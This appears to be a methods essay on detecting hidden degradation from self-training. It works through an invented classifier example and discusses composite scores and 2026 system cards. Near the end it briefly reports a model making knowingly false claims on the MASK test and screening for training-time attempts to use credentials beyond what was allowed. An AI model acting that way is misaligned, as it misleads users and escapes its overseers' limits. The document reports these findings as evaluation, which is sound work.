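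Test error counts as flat only if the whole 90% interval for its change lies within equivalence bounds that researchers choose before the experiment, such as −1 to +1 percentage points. The lack of a significant change is not enough, because a small test set could miss almost any change. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* builds on a method that uses equivalence bounds.

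The developer writes down this bound, the alarm thresholds and the stopping rule before round 1. The plan also has to include several seeds. MedForge-RSI, another project in the census, registered its configurations in advance and found that the best result from a single run often failed to replicate with other seeds.

**Item records.** The developer releases the model's answer, its confidence at full precision and its OOD score for every item, round and seed. Readers can then try another cut-off or look for a pattern in the losses. Publishing the test items could put them into a future training set, so it may be safer to publish only identifiers and results.

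### An example with invented numbers

All the numbers in this example are invented. A developer runs three rounds of self-training on a road sign classifier, using three seeds that all start from the same round-0 model. The audit set contains 4,000 photographs, each of a different sign. The near-OOD set contains 1,000 photographs of foreign signs that belong to none of the classifier's classes, and the far-OOD set contains 1,000 photographs of shop fronts. The OOD score is the energy, with the cut-off fixed at the value that flagged 5% of ID photographs in round 0.

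The developer also trains a control on the same photographs with their true labels. They leave the audit data unused until the end of round 3. Before round 1, they decide to count a change in test error of less than one point as flat. They set an alarm for a fall of more than five points in either OOD catch rate, and another for a rise of more than one point in ECE at the round-0 temperature. An alarm triggers only if the whole interval over items and all three seeds exceeds the threshold.

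| | Test error | Near-OOD caught | Far-OOD caught | False alarms | ECE, round-0 temperature | ECE, refitted temperature | Lost | Gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round 0 | 5.0% | 70% | 96% | 5.0% | 0.8% | 0.8% | – | – |
| Frozen control | 5.0% | 70% | 96% | 5.0% | 0.8% | 0.8% | 3 | 2 |
| Round 1 | 4.9% | 66% | 96% | 4.8% | 1.4% | 0.8% | 58 | 62 |
| Round 2 | 5.1% | 61% | 95% | 4.6% | 2.2% | 0.9% | 74 | 70 |
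| Round 3 | 5.2% | 54% | 95% | 4.1% | 3.0% | 0.9% | 88 | 80 |
| Round 3, range over seeds | 4.8–5.6% | 51–58% | 94–96% | 3.8–4.4% | 2.6–3.5% | 0.7–1.1% | 80–96 | 72–87 |
| True-label control, round 3 | 4.9% | 69% | 96% | 4.9% | 1.2% | 0.8% | 52 | 56 |
| True-label control, range over seeds | 4.7–5.2% | 68–70% | 95–97% | 4.7–5.1% | 1.0–1.4% | 0.7–0.9% | 48–58 | 50–62 |
| Change from round 0 to round 3 in points, 95% interval over items | −0.4 to +0.8 | −19 to −13 | −2.1 to +0.1 | −1.3 to −0.5 | +1.6 to +2.8 | −0.4 to +0.6 | – | – |

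Lost and gained photographs are relative to round 0. A full report would also give the range over seeds for rounds 1 and 2.

Test error is flat by the developer's definition. It rose by 0.2 points, with a 90% interval of −0.3 to +0.7 over items and −0.5 to +0.9 over seeds. 88 photographs went from correct to incorrect and 80 from incorrect to correct, which gives a paired standard error of 0.32 points for the change.

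The fall in near-OOD detection is real, since the catch rate fell in every round and each seed ended at least 12 points below round 0. The true-label control fell by only one point, so wrong pseudo-labels are a more likely cause than additional training. The size of the fall is less certain, with an interval of −19 to −13 points over items but −25 to −7 over seeds.

False alarms also fell, so part of the change may come from a general shift in the scores. Readers can use the item records to check this by choosing a new cut-off that restores the false alarm rate to 5%. If the catch rate then rose from 54% to 57%, the remaining loss of 13 points would mean that the classifier had become worse at separating foreign signs from familiar ones.

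The one-point fall in far-OOD detection could be noise and does not trigger an alarm. It was measured only on shop fronts, so it does not show whether detection changed for other far-OOD images.

The model is also overconfident if it keeps its round-0 temperature, but the developer can fix this by refitting the temperature. Expected calibration error (ECE) rose from 0.8% to 3.0% at the round-0 temperature, and refitting brought it down to 0.9%.

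The frozen control lost only three photographs, so measurement noise explains almost none of the loop's 88 losses. The true-label control lost 52, so most of the loop's losses probably come from retraining. The loop lost 36 more photographs than the true-label control and gained 24 more. Both differences are larger than the variation between seeds, which suggests that pseudo-labels changed more answers than true labels did. Whether those changes are harmful depends on which photographs were affected. If most of the extra losses were stop signs, the problem would be serious despite the flat test error.

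The developer can conclude that, after three rounds, this classifier's catch rate for foreign signs at its original cut-off fell by about 16 points, while test error changed by less than one point. They cannot conclude that self-training harms OOD detection in general, because they tested only one loop. They also cannot conclude that the features lost information, because the energy score alone cannot show that.

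### One score or many

A developer could reasonably combine all these columns into a single composite score. If the weights are chosen in advance, whoever decides whether to use the round-3 model can't pick whichever metric supports the decision they prefer. A composite score also requires only one significance test.

A composite score can also reveal a small decline in many metrics at once. If ten metrics with independent noise each fall by 1.5 standard errors, none is significant alone, but their average falls by 1.5 × √10 ≈ 4.7 of its own standard errors.

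The same arithmetic makes a composite score poor at detecting damage to one property. If one metric falls by four standard errors and the other nine do not change, the average falls by only 4/√10, or about 1.3, of its own standard errors, so the composite would hide the damage much as test error does. In ECG-RSI, a project in Chen and colleagues' census, the last round gained 0.38 points on seven external benchmarks, even though three of them got worse.

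The weights in a combined score can also decide whether it rises or falls. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its language model Claude Opus 5 reports results on AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge. The net score is the share of right answers minus the share of wrong ones, so declining to answer counts as zero. Compared with the earlier Claude Opus 4.8, right answers rose by 11% and wrong answers by 6%. If these are percentage points, the net score rose by five points. If a wrong answer harms a user twice as much as a right answer helps, a score weighted to match would fall by one point.

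On the same benchmark, a flat composite score also hid a change. In Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Mythos 5.1 had a net score of 0.57, slightly below its predecessor Mythos 5 but within the error bars. Mythos 5.1 declined fewer questions, so it gave more right answers and more wrong ones. The net score still has an advantage over accuracy alone, which would have shown only the improvement.

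A composite score is useful alongside the full table but should not replace it. When deciding whether to use a model, setting a separate limit for each metric is safer than relying on the composite score, because an improvement in one metric cannot offset a decline in another.

### What developers publish

The 2026 system cards, which are documents that developers publish about new models, compare successive models on some properties other than accuracy. AA-Omniscience is the closest to a confidence metric, because a model that can detect when it is likely to be wrong can decline to answer. Anthropic reports the shares of right, wrong and declined answers on this test, but not how many questions went from right to wrong between models.

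Anthropic also reports some declines. On MASK, which tests whether a model contradicts its own stated beliefs under pressure, Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 was less honest than several recent Claude models. It was more willing to make claims it knew were false when its instructions asked for them. The test used 904 prompts, and the card gives 95% intervals. The model improved on most ability tests, so a reader who saw only those would have missed the decline.

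Another result in this card shows why models should be compared on the same data. Anthropic screened training sessions for attempts to use passwords or other credentials that the model should not have. It found none for Mythos 5.1 in a fixed set of training environments that earlier models had also used. Across all its training environments, including newer ones, the rate was 0.43%. Without the fixed set, a change in the environments could be mistaken for a change in the model.

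Neither Anthropic card has a heading for calibration error or OOD detection, though a chapter could still include such figures. The Opus 5 card has a section called "Overconfidence", but it tests whether the model reads the documentation before running an unfamiliar command, which measures caution rather than calibration.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) lists only one test under hallucinations, "Performance in Cases Flagged by Users", and has no heading for calibration in its chapters on hallucinations and alignment. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) lists the same test. Using the same test for successive models makes them easier to compare, but the comparison depends on how OpenAI chose the cases. If users flagged mistakes by an earlier model, the test would consist of that model's failures, and a newer model could score better without being more accurate overall.

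None of these comparisons isolates the effect of self-training, because successive commercial models differ in many other ways. Training a flagship model three times to measure variation between seeds would also be impractical. But a developer could repeat only the self-training stage from one saved checkpoint to measure how much its results vary between seeds.
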